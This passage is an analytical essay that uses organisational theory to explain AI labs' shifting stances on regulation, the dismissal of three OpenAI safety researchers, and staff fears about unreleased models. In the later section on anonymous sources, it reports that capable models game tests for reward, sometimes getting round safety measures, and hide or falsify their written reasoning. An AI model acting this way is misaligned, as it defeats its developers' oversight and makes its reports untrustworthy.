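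In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March gave a general account of how companies function despite such disagreements. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others who want different things, not as an organisation with a single goal such as maximising profit. The members bargain with each other and cooperate in return for pay, budgets or promises about policy. Later writers used the term "dominant coalition" for the members whose agreement the organisation needs in order to act.

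According to Cyert and March, the members treat each goal as a minimum standard and turn to whichever one the firm is failing to meet. They never combine their demands into a single consistent ranking. In a factory, sales managers may want many varieties of a product while production managers want long, uniform runs. The firm can favour one group this month and the other the next, without ever deciding which matters more. Cyert and March called this sequential attention to goals.

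Suppose a lab wants to stay within three months of its strongest rival and to lose no more than five leading researchers in any quarter. A bill requiring audits would slow its releases but please its researchers.

| Quarter | Months behind the rival | Leading researchers lost | What the leaders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | Oppose the bill, to catch up |
| Second | 2 | 9 | Support the bill, to keep staff |
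| Third | 5 | 3 | Ask for exemptions, to catch up |

The lab changes its position twice, though nobody has changed their mind about whether audits are a good idea. It could avoid this by meeting both standards at once. Cyert and March thought that spare resources, which they called organisational slack, often make that possible, but a lab in a close race has little slack.

Curi's report suggests that leading researchers had joined OpenAI's dominant coalition, at least on safety and regulation. She writes that any deal the labs make with the government or with one another will also have to satisfy their top scientists. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. She also writes that researchers at Anthropic complicated attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after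 the dispute over its terms.

However, few researchers probably have this sort of power. Pachocki and Chen hold senior posts that let them influence decisions directly, but most of the 394 signatories at OpenAI do not.

### The garbage can model

Sequential attention assumes that people know what they want, even if they want different things. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen instead described "organized anarchies", such as universities, whose members have unclear preferences, do not fully understand how their own work produces results, and take part in decisions intermittently. Frontier labs arguably fit the second part of this description well, since nobody fully understands how their models work.

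In such an organisation, four streams flow largely independently of one another.

- Problems are anything that worries people inside or outside the organisation, such as a security breach or an angry research team.
- Solutions are ideas that somebody already favours and would like to use. People who believe in independent audits, for instance, may recommend them after almost any scandal.
- Participants come and go, and have limited time.
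- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organisation has to decide something, such as a vote on a bill or a launch date.

When an organisation has a decision to make, people throw in whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, as if into a garbage can. The outcome depends heavily on what else is happening that week.

Cohen, March and Olsen turned the idea into a computer simulation in which every problem takes a certain amount of energy to solve. A decision happens once the people working on a choice have put in enough energy to solve all the problems attached to it. In each period, people and problems move to the choice that seems closest to a decision.

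Suppose OpenAI's executives must decide whether to support an audit bill, and two problems, researchers' anger and fear of slower releases, have become attached to the decision. Each problem needs 2.2 units of energy, so the executives need 4.4 in total. Three executives each put in 1 unit a week, of which 0.6 is effective, which gives 1.8 effective units a week. After two weeks they have contributed only 3.6. After three weeks they have contributed 5.4, which is enough for a decision by *resolution*, meaning that they decide and both problems are solved.

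Now suppose that after two weeks both problems move to a different choice, such as whether to cancel a launch. With no problems attached to the bill, the executives can decide on it at once, but the researchers are still angry and the releases may still slow down. This kind of decision is called *flight*. In the third kind, *oversight*, a new choice comes up while all the problems are attached to other choices, and people settle it quickly without considering the problems.

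The simulation had 10 decision makers, 10 choices and 20 problems over 20 periods, and the three researchers ran it under 324 combinations of workload, structure and timing.

- Resolution was not the most common way of deciding, except when the workload was light or the rules kept problems from moving between choices.
- A heavier workload led to slower decisions that solved fewer problems.
- People and problems tended to follow each other from one choice to the next, so the same people kept meeting the same problems in new settings.
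- Important problems, and those that arrived early, were more likely to be solved.
- Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones, because problems crowded around them.

These results depend on the rules of the simulation. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued in 2001 that the program represents the verbal theory poorly. For example, it has no separate stream of solutions, only a number for how effective people's energy is. The model is therefore more useful as a source of explanations to test than as evidence of how real organisations behave.

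### Opposing a rule and later supporting it

Both theories can explain how a company comes to support regulation it had resisted. On the sequential account, OpenAI's leaders prioritised growth until the incidents and the staff's unhappiness brought safety and retention below an acceptable level. On the garbage can account, the California audit bill happened to reach a deadline just when people were looking for a way to act on several problems, and some people already wanted audits.

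The late endorsement in California looks like a garbage can decision. A few months earlier, the Hugging Face breach had not yet happened, so it could not have been linked to the bill, and research leaders might have been too busy to take part. But a company can also delay an endorsement to win changes to a bill, so the timing alone does not show which happened.

The theories predict different things about similar choices made at about the same time. If OpenAI's leaders were attending to a neglected goal, as sequential attention suggests, they should have treated similar bills alike. If their position depended on who took part in each decision and which problems were under discussion, they might have backed one bill and opposed another in the same month. Within a few weeks, OpenAI backed the bills in both Illinois and California, called for national rules and cancelled a launch. This consistency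 favours sequential attention, although four decisions is a small sample.

Policymakers in Washington have complained that AI companies support proposals at some times and oppose them at others. Sequential attention also predicts this, and suggests that OpenAI's new position may not last. If the incidents stop and a rival pulls ahead, the leaders would prioritise speed again. But if they have learned that their models are more dangerous than they thought, as the company's reply to Curi implies, they should keep supporting regulation even when it hurts the company.

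A simpler explanation, which requires neither theory, is that a company expecting regulation anyway can gain by supporting a version it finds acceptable. Brockman's conduct might fit this, since he signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump in September, and Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. One set of national rules could suit a lab better than 50 sets of state rules. This explanation fits OpenAI's support for two state bills less well, unless the company expected them to pass without its support.

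### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which gave the July statement its name. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

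OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. After they published a letter to its safety committees on 8 October, the company replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, and denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

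The researchers gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) and in posts quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

| | What the researcher says OpenAI objected to | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
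| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Opening a sensitive email to an executive | She had access for recruiting, opened it by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak believed the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote on X that the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three researchers denied being the source of a recent press leak about new models that would be harder to monitor.

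Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. Hundreds of employees signed the July statement and kept their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to Wiblin, the Wall Street Journal later reported that the dismissals began with an investigation into leaks. Most companies would dismiss an employee who leaked their secrets.

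Other evidence supports the researchers. Wiblin points out that OpenAI dismissed all three in meetings at the same hour but gave each a different and rather weak reason, then said it had a more serious one that it would not describe. A company that tolerates critical posts can still object when staff give outsiders the means to check its claims. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz also recalls that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 in another dispute about sharing information.

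Neither account is proven. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by letting an independent person read the investigation's findings in confidence and say whether they justified dismissal. Until then, its remaining staff have to guess what their colleagues did wrong. An employee who thinks there is even a one-in-four chance that the real offence was cooperating with METR has good reason to be careful about talking to METR. So the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI did not intend this.

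The researchers asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access Altman had promised, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to protect open discussion with other safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later actions are more informative.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have far less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, Transluce has only six weeks, and METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers said Altman's promise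 had been watered down. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said they met its commitments under the voluntary agreement with Trump.

Another dispute began in early December. According to Elbadil, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had limited its work to one part of a single model's training, and an OpenAI employee replied that this part was the complete training history of a frontier model.

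### Two resignations

Two other researchers left by choice. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in early September because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. He accused both companies of playing with people's lives, according to Mediafax. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October and called its attitude to risk inadequate.

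Coxon's career shows a limit to sorting between labs. Changing employers, as Anthropic's founders did, does not help somebody who objects to the race itself, and such a person may leave the frontier labs altogether. The lab then loses a worried employee, but the public support from Coxon's colleagues suggests that his departure may also have persuaded some of them, or at least made them more willing to say what they already thought.

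His resignation did not obviously change Anthropic's policy. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, but he had already signed the July statement and had worried about the risks for years.

### What two dozen anonymous sources can establish

By November the argument inside the labs had moved from regulation to whether they should release their newest models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

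The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting round safety measures. Researchers rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

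An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

This many sources can establish that the debate exists. Two dozen people at different companies would struggle to invent the same dispute, and neither spokesperson denied it in the replies Mills quotes. Named sources also support some of the account. Pachocki had admitted that monitoring was getting harder, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

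The sources cannot establish how common these views are, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 think its models are too dangerous to release. If 20% of the worried employees and 1% of the others talk to reporters, the reporters will hear from 20 worried people and 9 others. About 69% of their sources will be worried, compared with 10% of the staff. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the two companies, so "many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority.

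Outsiders also cannot check the technical claims because, as Inc. Russia notes, the labs have not published details of the unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price before the market opened that day, so if the story was meant to advertise how powerful the companies' models are, investors do not seem to have been impressed.

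October's dismissals may be why the sources were anonymous, since some of OpenAI's researchers had earlier criticised the company under their own names. Ordinary confidentiality rules would explain the anonymity just as well, because the sources were describing unreleased products.

Six days after the report, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a training delay in its reply to Mills, so press coverage did not cause it either. The internal debate may have contributed, but Amodei had his own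 reasons for wanting to slow down, and his published statements don't distinguish them from his employees' concerns.
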